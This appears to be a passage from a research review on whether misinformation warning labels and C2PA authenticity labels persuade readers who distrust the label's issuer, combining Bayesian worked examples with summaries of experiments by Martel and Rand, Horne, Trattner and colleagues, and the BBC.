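So far only the reader's opinion of the video has changed, but the label is also evidence about the certifier. Suppose she gives a video of a bishop robbing a bank only a 10 per cent chance of being genuine, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the certifier is captured. Among 10,000 cases like this, the labelled videos would divide as follows.

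| | Genuine and labelled | Fake and labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Honest certifier | 640 | 144 |
| Captured certifier | 160 | 1,440 |

Of the 2,384 labelled videos, 800 are genuine, so her estimate that the video is genuine rises from 10 to about 34 per cent. But 1,600 come from a captured certifier, so her estimate that the certifier is captured rises from 20 to about 67 per cent. The label makes her trust the video somewhat more and the certifier much less. If she later learns for certain that the video was genuine, her estimate of capture returns to 20 per cent. If she learns that it was fake, the estimate rises to 91 per cent.

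This is hard on an honest certifier, because its most important labels are on surprising events, and those labels reduce trust in it the most until someone else confirms them. If a second, equally implausible video appears with the same label before then, her confidence in it should rise only from 10 to 14 per cent.

A certifier can earn trust by refusing to label an item. If the reader had seen it examine the bishop video and decline to label it, her estimate of the probability that it was captured would have fallen from 20 to about 5 per cent, since a captured certifier would probably have approved the video. She rarely sees a refusal, though, because an item can lack a label for many other reasons. Publishing a list of rejected items would be easy, and by this reasoning it might increase trust in a doubted certifier more than issuing more labels would.

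Collins and colleagues found some evidence that people revise their trust in a speaker according to how expected the speaker's claims are. An expected claim raised ratings of the speaker's reliability by about half a point out of ten, both in the Swedish sample and in the online repeat. An unexpected claim lowered them by 1.1 points in Sweden, but in the repeat the fall was too small to distinguish from no change. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their view of a source.

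People may revise too far. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, argue that people learn too much from one report when they are unsure about both the facts and the expert. A later version of the paper calls this mistake "pre-screening". Hsiaw and Cheng suppose that a person first uses the report to judge the expert, then uses that revised judgement to decide how much the same report should count. In the bishop example, she would first raise the chance of capture to 67 per cent, then weigh the label as though 67 per cent had been her starting estimate. She would end at 14 per cent instead of 34, because she would have counted the video's implausibility against the certifier twice.

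The paper derives several effects from this error: first impressions of credibility last, excessive distrust is hard to undo, and two people who encounter the same experts in different orders can end up disagreeing. If this is right, a certifier whose first widely seen label looks wrong may not regain readers' trust just by being accurate afterwards.

Even people who don't make such a mistake can end up further apart. Suppose two readers are both 50 per cent confident in a video, but one thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the certifier has been captured and the other is sure it is hostile. The same label moves the first to 89 per cent and the second to 33 per cent. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that different starting views about sources can polarise people even when their prior opinions on the question don't affect how they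 read the evidence. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, explain where such starting views might come from. In their model, people check sources against their own reasoning, and a small bias in that reasoning can grow into large differences in whom they trust, sometimes even when everyone sees the same variety of sources. A divided country could therefore split over a label even if its people are intelligent and think about the evidence.

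### Statements against interest

A captured certifier labels what suits its controller, so a distrusting reader can treat its label as strong evidence for a video that damages the controller, but not for one that flatters it. Suppose a certifier controlled by a government labels a video that embarrasses that government, such as one of soldiers looting a shop. It might occasionally do this for a genuine video, when too many witnesses exist for a denial to work, but it has almost no reason to certify an embarrassing fake. If it certifies 10 per cent of genuine embarrassing videos and 0.5 per cent of fake ones, the likelihood ratio is 20. A reader who is certain of capture and starts out 50 per cent confident that the video is genuine should move to 95 per cent. One who starts at the same point but thinks capture as likely as not should reach 97 per cent.

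In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) tested a political version of this idea, drawing on Calvert's formal model, in which a biased adviser is especially informative when he rejects a policy that everyone expected him to support. In May 2010, Berinsky gave nearly 1,600 Americans news stories about a false rumour that President Obama's health reform would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with officials. Some stories only repeated the rumour. Others added a correction quoting medical and pensioners' associations, and some of these also quoted a Republican or a Democratic politician rejecting the rumour. The Republican's correction ran against his party's interest, since Republicans opposed the reform.

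Fifty-eight per cent of people who read the Republican's correction rejected the rumour, compared with 50 per cent of a control group who read no story. Among people who passed two attention checks, it was the most effective correction for both Republicans and Democrats, which counts against the idea that people merely follow their own side's politicians. But its lead over the Democratic correction was not statistically significant, even among these attentive readers, and a week later the differences between the groups were no longer significant either. Readers also saw the Republican's correction only alongside the other corrections. The Republican, Senator John Isakson, had helped to draft the provision behind the rumour, so readers who knew this might have thought he was defending his own work.

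I think the logic is stronger than this evidence for it, but it works only if the reader agrees about where the certifier's interest lies. A government may gain from a video that shames a previous minister or a rival faction, and a reader who thinks politics is staged may suspect it of conceding a small embarrassment to make a later lie more believable. Opportunities are also scarce, because distrusted governments mostly certify what helps them. Field trials would have to test whether credible or unexpected speakers can serve the same purpose more regularly.

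### Habit, attention and social cost

All this assumes that the reader notices who issued the label and gives that some weight. On a rival account, which has several versions, labels mostly work in other ways.

On one account, labels work by drawing attention. *Belief in False Information* (2026), a literature review, describes warning labels as creating a "cognitive pause" that prompts people to reconsider their first reaction. On this view, it matters little who issued the label. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) describes fact-checks as both correcting the particular belief and making people more discerning about what they read next.

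Another version stresses habit. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, studied 2,476 people and argue that social media rewards teach users to share whatever attracts attention, until they do so automatically in response to cues on the platform. Someone sharing out of habit would pay little attention to a label, whoever issued it. The study is about sharing, so it is indirect evidence about belief. Transparent Replications also tried to reproduce the results of one of the study's experiments from the original data and code, and found many problems (*Report #12*).

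In the third version, a person may avoid sharing a post labelled "false" because friends will see the label too. MIT Sloan reports that Cameron Martel and David Rand suggest this as one reason for their finding that warnings work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. They also suggest that labels prompt closer scrutiny, and that some politically engaged Republicans express distrust because they have picked up the cue to do so, without holding it deeply. The last suggestion would reconcile the finding with Bayes' rule, since such people may privately think the fact-checker is probably right.

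The certifier can matter even to inattentive readers. Collins and colleagues describe an older theory of persuasion in which people who don't care much about a topic use the source as a quick cue and skip the argument. Such a reader who dislikes the government might quickly dismiss its seal and reach much the same result as a careful reader. A label can also include its own argument. *The Laziness of the Crowd* cites an experiment by Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs in which people trusted community-written notes more than plain misinformation flags, mainly because the notes explained what was wrong. Readers who can check an explanation themselves need less trust in whoever wrote it.

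### What each account predicts

The two accounts often make the same prediction about whether a label works. Their predictions differ when an experiment changes the certifier or examines something other than the labelled item.

| Test | If readers weigh the certifier | If habit, attention or social cost drives the response |
|---|---|---|
| Put a more distrusted name on the same label | The effect shrinks, and reverses if readers think the certifier hostile | The effect stays about the same |
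| Label an item that readers find implausible | Trust in the certifier falls | Trust in the certifier stays about the same |
| Certify something that damages the certifier | The label has a larger effect than usual | The label has its usual effect |
| Reveal that the certifier has labelled fakes as genuine | Its later labels lose force | Its later labels work as before, or fade as people get used to them |
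| Put warnings on some items and look at the unlabelled false ones | Belief rises, since the item seems to have passed a check (implied authenticity) | Belief falls if the warnings have made people more careful |
| Compare private belief with public sharing | Sharing changes because belief does | Social cost reduces sharing even where belief stays put |

The result of the first test is easy to misread. If a label moves people who tell a pollster that they distrust its issuer, that refutes the Bayesian account only if their distrust is close to total. A person who says "I don't trust them" might put the chance of capture at 30 per cent or at 95. In the worked example, the label should move them from 50 to 76 per cent in the first case and only to 51 in the second. Most surveys record the same answer for both. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would have to ask participants, before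 showing them the label, how many fakes out of a hundred they think this certifier would label as genuine.

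## Do warning labels work on people who distrust fact-checkers?

Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT tested warning labels in 2021 and 2022 in experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. The labels lowered belief in false headlines even among people with low trust in fact-checkers, but by about half as much as in the whole sample. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) describes the research, which began with a survey to measure trust in fact-checkers.

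### Who distrusts fact-checkers

Martel and Rand asked 1,000 social media users eight questions, such as how often they could trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly, and combined the answers into one score. The score was highly reliable and helped to predict whether participants chose to see warning labels in a later task.

Trust in fact-checkers fell the further right people leaned. According to MIT Sloan, Republican-leaning participants were less trusting whether the fact-checking organisation leaned right or left, so a conservative fact-checker might not win them over. Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, reasoned better in tests or had stronger web skills trusted fact-checkers even less, while these traits made no difference among Democrats. Ignorance of what fact-checkers do is therefore a poor explanation for the distrust. Well-informed Republicans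 may have examined the fact-checkers' record more closely, or they may simply hear more of what their party's politicians say about it.

### Twenty-one experiments with headlines

For the main experiments, Martel and Rand recruited 14,133 people in the United States and showed them true and false headlines, balanced between material favouring each party. They randomly assigned participants to see either no labels or warnings like Facebook's on most of the false headlines. In ten experiments participants rated the accuracy of each headline, and in eleven they said how willing they would be to share it. Sixteen of the 21 experiments used the same design on eight recruitment websites, showing each person 12 headlines from a pool of 108, so the results don't depend on one site's volunteers. The other five used 24 or 36 headlines.

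| Effect of the warnings on false headlines | All participants | Participants with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Down 27.6% | Down 12.9% |
| Willingness to share | Down about 25% | Down 16.7% |

These reductions are relative to the group that saw no labels. The labels still had an effect among the quarter of participants with the least trust and among those furthest to the right, and Rand saw no sign of backfire in either group.

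The difference in the sharing row is less certain than the one in the belief row. In *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel reported an earlier analysis of 21 experiments with a slightly larger sample. It found that trust affected how much the labels changed belief, but found no evidence that trust affected how much they changed sharing.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how heavily readers discounted the warnings. Suppose that people who see no label give a false headline a 40 per cent chance of being true, and that an honest fact-checker's warning has a likelihood ratio of 40, like the honest certifier's label in the earlier example. A reader who fully trusted the fact-checker would then drop from 40 per cent to under 2 per cent. The average reader's belief falls by only 27.6 per cent, from 40 per cent to 29 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, a reader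 would end at 29 per cent if they saw a 60 per cent chance that the fact-checker was captured. The low-trust reader ends at 35 per cent, which corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of capture.

The same averages could arise if some participants noticed the warnings and believed them completely while everyone else ignored them. Average belief would fall to 29 per cent if nearly three in ten participants were believers of this kind, and 13 per cent would be enough to produce the average among low-trust participants. Accuracy ratings also aren't exactly probabilities, so the calculation shows only that even the average participant gave the labels much less weight than an honest fact-checker's labels would deserve.

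### Why a distrusted warning still has an effect

A reader can think that fact-checkers are unfair and still accept their verdicts. Martel and Rand suggest that some people trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. Suppose Republicans and Democrats each make 100 false claims, and a fact-checker labels 60 of the Republican ones, 10 of the Democratic ones and no true claims. A Republican would be right to call this unfair and to believe every label. If a survey measured her trust by asking whether fact-checkers are fair, she would score low, yet a warning would persuade her. Under Bayes' rule, a warning is weaker evidence that a claim is false if fact-checkers also label true claims, but overlooking the other side's false claims doesn't weaken it.

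People may also trust a particular verdict more than they trust fact-checkers in general. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) asked Americans to rate individual fact-checks on a scale from 0 to 1. The average trust rating was 0.64 among Biden supporters and 0.56 among Trump supporters, a much smaller gap than one might expect from the public argument over fact-checking.

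The score predicted who chose to see warnings, which is some evidence against Martel and Rand's idea that some Republicans exaggerate their distrust. But turning down a warning in a survey is no harder than expressing distrust.

Labels might work without trust by making people scrutinize a post more closely or fear for their reputation. These explanations can't account for the whole effect, because the labels' effect on belief was less than half as large among people with low trust. They could still account for much of the effect that remains in that group. Reputation explains the sharing results a little more easily, because the effect on sharing was only about a third smaller among people with low trust. But participants only stated an intention to share, and none of their friends would see the post.

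### Changing the name on the warning

In these experiments the warnings always came from fact-checkers, so the results don't show how much the issuer matters. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested this by keeping the warning the same and changing its named source. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter each saw eight posts, four of them false, and rated how much they trusted each one and how likely they were to share it. One group saw no warnings. The other four groups saw warnings on the false posts, with each group's attributed to a different source: the platform, other users, an AI tool or fact-checkers.

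Across the whole sample, the issuer mattered little. All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts, with effects ranging from 0.27 standard deviations for the platform's warning to 0.43 for the AI tool's. Once Horne corrected for the number of comparisons, no two warnings differed significantly. The effects on sharing were smaller, partly because participants were already so reluctant to share the posts that a label could hardly reduce sharing further.

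The warnings' effects differed more by issuer once Horne took account of trust in the press. Before the experiment he had asked participants whether news organisations were able, well-meaning and honest, and turned the answers into a score from −6 to +6, with a median of −1. Among people who scored below zero, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, the fact-checkers' by 0.21 and other users' by 0.20, while the platform's had no reliable effect. Among people who scored zero or more, all four warnings worked and the AI one had no advantage.

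The table uses Horne's regression estimates to show how much each warning should change a person's total trust in the four false posts, which is scored from −4 to +4.

| Issuer of the warning | Strong distrust of news organisations (−4) | Neutral (0) | Strong trust (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | −0.07 | −0.51 | −0.95 |
| Other users | −0.19 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.22 | −0.56 | −0.90 |
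| AI tool | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.64 |

At the lowest possible score, −6, the predicted effect of a fact-checker's warning is −0.05, which is almost zero. The outer columns are rough because the estimates assume a linear effect and few people have extreme scores. Still, the pattern is close to what Bayes' rule predicts when readers distrust the issuer more. Attention alone can't easily explain it, since the AI tool's warning should be no more noticeable than the platform's.

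Horne attributes this to people who distrust the press seeing AI as neutral, whereas humans are behind the other three. One participant wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media." Political leaning didn't significantly change which warnings worked, although the platform's warning had less than half as much effect on conservatives as on liberals. Horne measured trust in news organisations and platforms, not in fact-checkers, so the results for fact-checkers' warnings rest on the assumption that people regard fact-checkers as part of the press.

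Earlier experiments produced different rankings. NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020) describes a study in which Yaqub, Memon, Patil and colleagues asked roughly 1,500 Americans whether they would share headlines, some of which carried a notice that a named group disputed them.

| Who disputed the headline | Democrats' intended sharing | Republicans' intended sharing |
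|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking journalists | Down 61% | Down 19% |
| Major news outlets | Down 36% | Down 4.5% |
| A majority of Americans | Down 37% | Down 6.7% |
| Computer algorithms using AI | Down 40% | Up 8.1% |

In this study, the AI notice was the worst choice for Republicans, who on average trust the press least. The study measured sharing rather than belief, which may explain part of the conflict with Horne. Participants' most common reason for wanting to share a fake story was that it was funny, and a warning does little to discourage people from sharing a joke. Many participants also couldn't recall the notices afterwards, according to a later paper on the same question.

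*Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) reports two experiments on political headlines with 1,176 online workers. In the first, people who saw the warning "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com" classified 62 per cent of headlines correctly, against 56 per cent without warnings. Warnings from a machine-learning algorithm made no significant difference, even when the label put the algorithm's accuracy at 97 per cent. Forty per cent of participants had a lot or a great deal of trust in the fact-checkers' warning, compared with 25 per cent for the plain algorithm's.

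In the second experiment, Seo and her co-authors removed the publisher's name from every headline, and the fact-checkers' warning no longer had a significant effect. A new algorithm warning, with a bar chart rating the source, the content and the picture, raised correct rejection of fake headlines from 70 to 78 per cent, although people trusted it less than the fact-checkers' warning. Showing the reasons for the warning may have made up for the lower trust, which would explain how a warning can work even when people trust it less. None of the warnings clearly improved people's judgement of new headlines shown without labels a few minutes later.

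Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy*, used a copy of Twitter on which invented candidates for Congress posted true and false claims about COVID-19. When conservatives read false posts by conservative candidates, a warning from an algorithm lowered belief more than one from other users. Conservatives responded to every warning on false posts by liberal candidates. Horne reports that warnings from the algorithm, other users and fact-checkers worked equally well among liberals. The algorithm's and fact-checkers' warnings are harder to compare, though, because the algorithm's label had a pop-up note saying that third-party fact-checkers had helped to develop it.

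Later work hasn't settled which labels work best. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, surveyed 1,003 American adults, who rated fact-checkers' labels the most effective and other users' labels the least. Republicans rated every kind of label lower than Democrats did. People with less trust in the news also rated every kind lower, including the algorithm's, which conflicts with Horne's finding that the AI warning remained effective among people who distrust the press. But Jia and Lee asked which labels people thought would work, and Seo's second experiment had already shown that these can differ from the labels that do work. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, a 2025 experiment, an AI indicator swayed people more than an expert's judgement did, and wrong AI indicators misled them.

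The wording may matter as much as the date. "Computer algorithms using AI" in 2020 and "an AI tool" a few months after ChatGPT launched probably meant different things to readers, and opinions of AI have shifted again since. A platform could not safely conclude from Horne's results that an AI label will work on people who distrust the press in a few years, especially if its mistakes become well known or users associate it with an unpopular company.

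### Outside the United States

Andi and Fletcher, in *Moving the needle on misinformation?*, tested labels on false coronavirus posts with about 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the UK. The labels had the strongest effects in India and negligible effects in the UK. Within the three countries, the labels were neither more nor less effective on people who trusted social media, which is some evidence against attributing the difference to India's high scores in international trust polls. But samples of this size can miss moderate differences, and the countries differ in many ways besides trust, such as how many people believed the posts to begin with.

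Full fact-checks, which give detailed reasons, have a stronger record abroad than short labels. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested them at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK, and the fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries. The main comparison was between countries, so it doesn't show how well the fact-checks worked on people who distrusted the organisations behind them. But the four countries have very different institutions, so it's unlikely that fact-checks work only where trust is high.

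Arechar and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, prompted people to think about accuracy or gave them brief tips on spotting false news. Both methods generally improved the quality of the news people were willing to share, and neither requires trust in a fact-checker. This supports the idea that warning labels work partly by making people pay attention to accuracy. The methods also offer a fallback in countries where no fact-checker is widely trusted.

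However, prompts and warnings can also make people warier of true information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation tended to have this effect. Part of a warning's effect on a distrusting reader may therefore be general suspicion, which she would apply just as readily to a true headline.

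Few of these researchers measured trust in whoever issued the label.

| Research | Countries | What the researchers measured about trust |
|---|---|---|
| Martel and Rand | United States | Trust in fact-checkers |
| Horne | United States | Trust in news organisations and in platforms |
| Seo and colleagues | United States | Trust in the warning, after participants had seen it |
| Jia, Boltz and colleagues | United States | Political leaning, and whether the label seemed objective and unbiased |
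| Andi and Fletcher | Brazil, India, UK | Trust in social media |
| Arechar and colleagues | 16 countries | No trust in an issuer, since the prompts named none |

Only Martel and Rand both measured participants' trust in fact-checkers and tested labels attributed to fact-checkers, and all their participants lived in the United States. Americans who distrust fact-checkers mostly suspect them of favouring the other party. In a country where the state owns the best-known fact-checker, distrust could be much stronger and more justified.

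### What an online experiment can miss

A survey score measures relative trust. Martel and Rand's lowest-scoring quarter of participants were less trusting than the rest, but some may have been only mildly sceptical. A single score also doesn't separate low trust from distrust, and if distrust is rare in the sample, an average for the whole group is weak evidence about distrustful participants.

The experiments may also build trust, because they put labels only on false items. A reader might think there is an 80 per cent chance that the fact-checker is captured and would put warnings on 80 per cent of headlines, true or false. She then sees a headline that she knows to be true, with no warning. An honest fact-checker would leave it unlabelled 98 per cent of the time and a captured one 20 per cent of the time, so by Bayes' rule her estimate of capture should fall to 45 per cent. After a second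 such headline it should fall to 14 per cent. A distrusting participant who sees a dozen headlines and no wrong label has good reason to start believing the warnings. On a real platform she would see warnings less often, and she may well remember the ones that turned out to be wrong.

People scrolling on a phone also presumably notice fewer warnings than participants in these experiments did. Jia, Boltz and their co-authors made participants identify the label's issuer before they could begin, and excluded from the analysis those who couldn't recall it afterwards. About 90 per cent of Horne's participants remembered seeing warnings, though on average they recalled only 60 per cent of the headlines that had carried one. This greater attention probably makes the effects look larger than they would be in daily use, but it makes the comparison between issuers more informative, because the issuer's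 name can only matter if people read it.

### Why endorsements may fare worse

The explanations for why warnings can work without trust mostly don't apply to authenticity labels, which are meant to create belief rather than doubt. A warning may make a reader look harder at a fabricated headline and notice an absurd claim or an odd source. Looking harder at a genuine photograph can't establish that it is genuine, and she may well find something odd in it. Sharing a post marked "false" could also embarrass her, but nobody will think less of her for ignoring one marked "authentic". Authenticity labels therefore have to rely much more on trust in the certifier.

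A label certifying that a headline is real has to overcome readers' general habit of doubt. Among participants in Seo's first experiment who saw no warnings, 73 per cent of judgements on fake headlines were correct, against only 40 per cent on real ones. A warning on a fake headline therefore pushes most readers the way they already lean. But 36 per cent of answers about real headlines were "unsure", and unsure readers are the most open to persuasion if they believe the certifier.

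A reader who weighs evidence perfectly could still accept a certifier's warnings and reject its endorsements, because she may expect it to make different mistakes with each. Suppose she thinks a health ministry puts warnings on 60 per cent of false rumours about medicines and 3 per cent of true reports. She also thinks it certifies 80 per cent of its real hospital footage as genuine, along with 40 per cent of its staged footage. If she starts out 50 per cent sure in each case, a warning makes her 95 per cent sure that a rumour is false, while an endorsement makes her only 67 per cent sure that a film is real. Warnings could be the weaker signal if the ministry used them to silence its critics.

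Endorsements influence people in general. In an experiment by Rand and colleagues, reported by SciTechDaily, warnings on some false stories raised willingness to share the unlabelled false ones from 29.8 to 36.2 per cent, an example of implied authenticity. When the researchers also put verification labels on some true stories, the figure for unlabelled false stories fell to 26.9 per cent, presumably because a missing label no longer looked like approval. These are averages, however, and could look much the same if a distrusting minority had ignored the verification labels or taken them as a reason for suspicion.

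## Do authenticity labels raise belief in distrusted sources?

Two experiments with hundreds or thousands of readers have tested labels built on C2PA records, and their results differ on how much the labels help an honest publisher. Feng (2023) and four co-authors ran the earlier one on an imitation of Twitter, where they showed 595 people in the US and the UK nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each image to give reliable information and how much they agreed with a claim about it, such as that a photograph showed a meteor falling into a volcano. They then rated the same posts again with an icon on each image that opened a panel listing its signers, dates and edits.

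The panels were good at exposing deception. Two of the images were misleading composites, and the panel showed the original pictures used to make them. Trust fell by 0.75 points for one composite and 0.65 for the other, and agreement with the false claims fell by slightly more. Even a distrusting reader has good reason to accept such evidence, because nobody passing off a composite as real would want to sign a record showing that it is one.

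Honest posts gained much less trust, and some lost a great deal. About half of the participants saw only complete records. The rest saw some records marked "incomplete", meaning someone edited the file in a program that doesn't support the standard, and some marked "invalid", meaning someone tampered with the record. The table shows how trust changed between the two rounds.

| Condition of the record | Image matched its claim | Image did not match its claim |
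|---|---|---|
| Complete, in a feed with only complete records | +0.05 (no clear change) | −0.24 |
| Complete, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Some of these changes may come from people seeing a post for the second time. Comparing the two halves of the sample avoids that problem because people were randomly assigned to feeds. People who saw one genuine news article with an incomplete record rated their trust in it 0.48 points lower than people who saw it with a complete one. Another genuine article scored 1.13 points lower with an invalid record.

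Participants seem to have read "incomplete" as a judgement on the picture, when it described only the provenance record. Nobody had told them what the word meant, and one suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Yet on average they rated their own understanding of the panels at 4.11 out of 5. Gaps in a record usually have innocent causes, such as old editing software, so this mistake would probably hurt an honest newsroom with a small budget more than a well-equipped propaganda office.

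Participants also drew conclusions from the signers' names. Some took "Adobe" as a hint that someone had manipulated the picture, while one said that seeing reputable news organisations' names had helped greatly. These comments suggest that the certifier matters, but the experiment did not vary the signers, so it can't show how much.

### Six news outlets in three countries

In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested the labels in a late 2024 survey of 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway, run through the polling firm YouGov. Each participant saw previews of six news articles, three from an outlet with high trust ratings in their own country and three from one with low ratings. The researchers chose the outlets from the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey.

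| Country | Outlet | Trust it | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | BBC News | 62% | 22% |
| UK | The Sun | 15% | 63% |
| US | CBS News | 52% | 28% |
| US | HuffPost | 39% | 32% |
| Norway | NRK | 80% | 10% |
| Norway | ABC Nyheter | 44% | 22% |

The picture in each preview had no label or one of three increasingly detailed Content Credentials labels. After each set of three articles, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they generally trusted information from the outlet. They also rated how fair, accurate and unbiased its images were, and how clear it was where the images came from and how they had been edited. The gains below are relative to unlabeled pictures.

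| Label below the picture | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Photographer, date, place and a note on edits | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel, with checks and a detailed edit history | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

Trust in the outlet averaged about 3.9 without a label and about 4.4 with the full panel. Trust was highest with the full panel in all three countries. The logo alone did not raise trust in the American outlets, which may be because few Americans knew what it stood for.

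Low-trust outlets gained slightly more from the labels than high-trust ones did, by 0.053 points for each step up in detail (p = 0.037). This is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers also tested whether the labels' effect varied with age, gender, politics, general trust in the media and familiarity with the outlet.

The extra gain is also small compared with the 1.05-point gap between the two kinds of outlet. If both kinds showed the full panel, the low-trust outlets would gain 3 × 0.053 = 0.16 points on the others and close about 15 per cent of the gap. Even if only the low-trust outlets showed it, they would gain about 0.67 points and still be 0.38 behind.

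Trattner and colleagues found no sign that the labels worked better or worse for people with more general trust in the news media (p = 0.21), although those people rated every outlet higher. This is the most encouraging result for reaching distrustful readers. Right-leaning participants trusted the outlets less, but the labels worked about as well on them as on others. In Martel and Rand's experiments, warnings changed belief about half as much among people who distrusted fact-checkers. Authenticity labels might depend less on trust than warnings do, but the two results may not conflict, because general trust in the news media is a poor measure of trust in the institution behind a particular label.

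### A distrusted outlet and a distrusted certifier

Of the three low-trust outlets, only The Sun had far more distrust than trust. More people trusted HuffPost and ABC Nyheter than distrusted them. Norway's lowest-rated outlet, Document.no, would have been a harder test, but Trattner and colleagues left it out because of what they describe as a history of spreading misinformation.

Even for The Sun, readers could easily have taken the label for an outside check on the newspaper, because it had its own logo and name. A reader might think there is an 80 per cent chance that The Sun would approve fakes that suit it, but only a 10 per cent chance that an outside body would. With the labelling rates from the earlier worked example, a label would raise her confidence in the picture from 50 to 55 per cent if she attributes it to The Sun, and to 89 per cent if she attributes it to the outside body.

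In practice no outside body checks the picture. Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues explain in *Media Provenance*, an account of C2PA trials at the BBC and in Norway, that a news publisher's certificate confirms its identity and implies no judgement of its editorial position. The publisher describes its own checks. If the labels helped The Sun because readers thought an outside body had checked the picture, the benefit could shrink once they learned how the system works. A ministry signing its own footage could not count on that misunderstanding, because its name would be the most prominent thing on the label.

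People often mistake a label on a picture for a rating of the article. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues asked 202 people in the UK and the US to choose articles from a mock news site. Some saw a C2PA label on certain pictures, others saw a simpler label that graded the image's record "A", and a control group saw neither. Both kinds of label raised trust in the articles, which they did not cover, but neither clearly raised trust in the pictures. Of the people who saw a label, 44 per cent thought it rated the article. A dishonest outlet could exploit this by putting a correctly signed photograph above a false story.

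Several features of the larger experiment probably made the labels look more effective than they would be in daily use:

- Most of the articles covered finance and economics, to avoid polarising topics. A reader has little reason to suspect a stock photograph in a story about share prices, whoever publishes it.
- Before rating each outlet, participants answered questions about whether they could tell who made the images, when, and whether anyone had verified them. These questions drew attention to the labels, and reminded people who saw no label of what was missing.
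- The full panel was always open. On live sites it usually sits behind a click, and only 4 per cent of Forstner's C2PA group clicked for more information. If 4 per cent of readers saw the full panel and the rest reacted only to the logo, the average gain in trust would be about 0.14 points instead of 0.50.

Every image was genuine, so the experiment could not show whether labels help people tell real pictures from fakes. The labels raised trust in the outlet, which helps readers only if the outlet deserves it. An outlet that signed staged photographs with equally full details might have gained as much trust. The researchers invented some of the details, writing descriptions where none were available and using the same placeholder text for edits throughout.

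According to Trattner and colleagues, Feng's experiment is the only other peer-reviewed test of these labels. Neither experiment compared labels from different signers on the same picture, and both took place in rich Western democracies. In Hungary or Greece, where fewer than a quarter of people trust the news, the labels might work better because there is more doubt to remove, or worse because readers doubt the signers too. These results don't favour either prediction.

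### The BBC's trials

The BBC has studied provenance labels since 2021. Monday and Strappelli (2024), in *Does provenance build trust?*, report that showing provenance information had a "primarily neutral impact on trust" among both BBC users and non-users, with some signs of an increase. They also report that it raised non-users' trust in content on BBC News, but give no figures. Non-users are the closest group in the BBC's research to a distrusting audience, though many of them may simply prefer other outlets. Trattner and colleagues instead found slightly larger gains in image credibility among an outlet's regular readers.

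The BBC's live trial produced more favourable results. After seeing the credentials, 83 per cent of respondents trusted the media more, and 96 per cent found the credentials useful. But the 1,200 respondents were self-selected. Bevan and colleagues explain that the trial gathered feedback from users who interacted with the feature, so few respondents are likely to have distrusted the BBC. According to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, BBC researchers said at a later conference that telling readers about an image's source could boost their trust in news photography, but the broader research supports a more modest claim.

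The BBC also compared kinds of image. Without provenance information, people trusted footage from members of the public most, then stock pictures, then the professional photographs that news editors choose. With the information, they trusted all three equally. If average trust hardly changed, trust in some of the footage from the public probably fell. Details about how journalists had checked a clip may have reminded viewers that it needed checking.

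In interviews, people said they would ideally want an independent body to do the checking, but in the BBC's design its own journalists do it. They compare the footage with other sources, locations and weather, and the BBC signs a summary of their work. A company called Truepic issued the certificate but has no role in the verification. The signature protects the summary from alteration when the clip is shared elsewhere, which helps people who trust the BBC but is of little use to those who don't.

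### When readers think real photographs are fake

Many people wrongly doubt genuine pictures, which makes authenticity labels more valuable. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) asked 2,870 British adults to read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Participants saw either the original news agency photograph or a close AI-made copy, with or without a line giving its source. They then had to say whether the image was AI-generated, with no option to answer "unsure".

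Among people who saw the genuine photograph without a credit, 47.2 per cent said AI had made it. Among those who saw it with the photographer's name and agency printed below, 42.9 per cent said so. Each group had roughly 700 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Both figures probably exaggerate the doubt, because people who had no idea still had to choose an answer and would split about evenly, and some may not have wondered about the picture until the researchers asked. Even so, a standard photo credit did little to reassure people.

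A credit line is a much weaker signal than a C2PA panel because it has no signature and anyone could type it. But news sites already use credit lines to tell readers where a picture came from, and participants spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page. Readers would be just as inattentive to a small icon.

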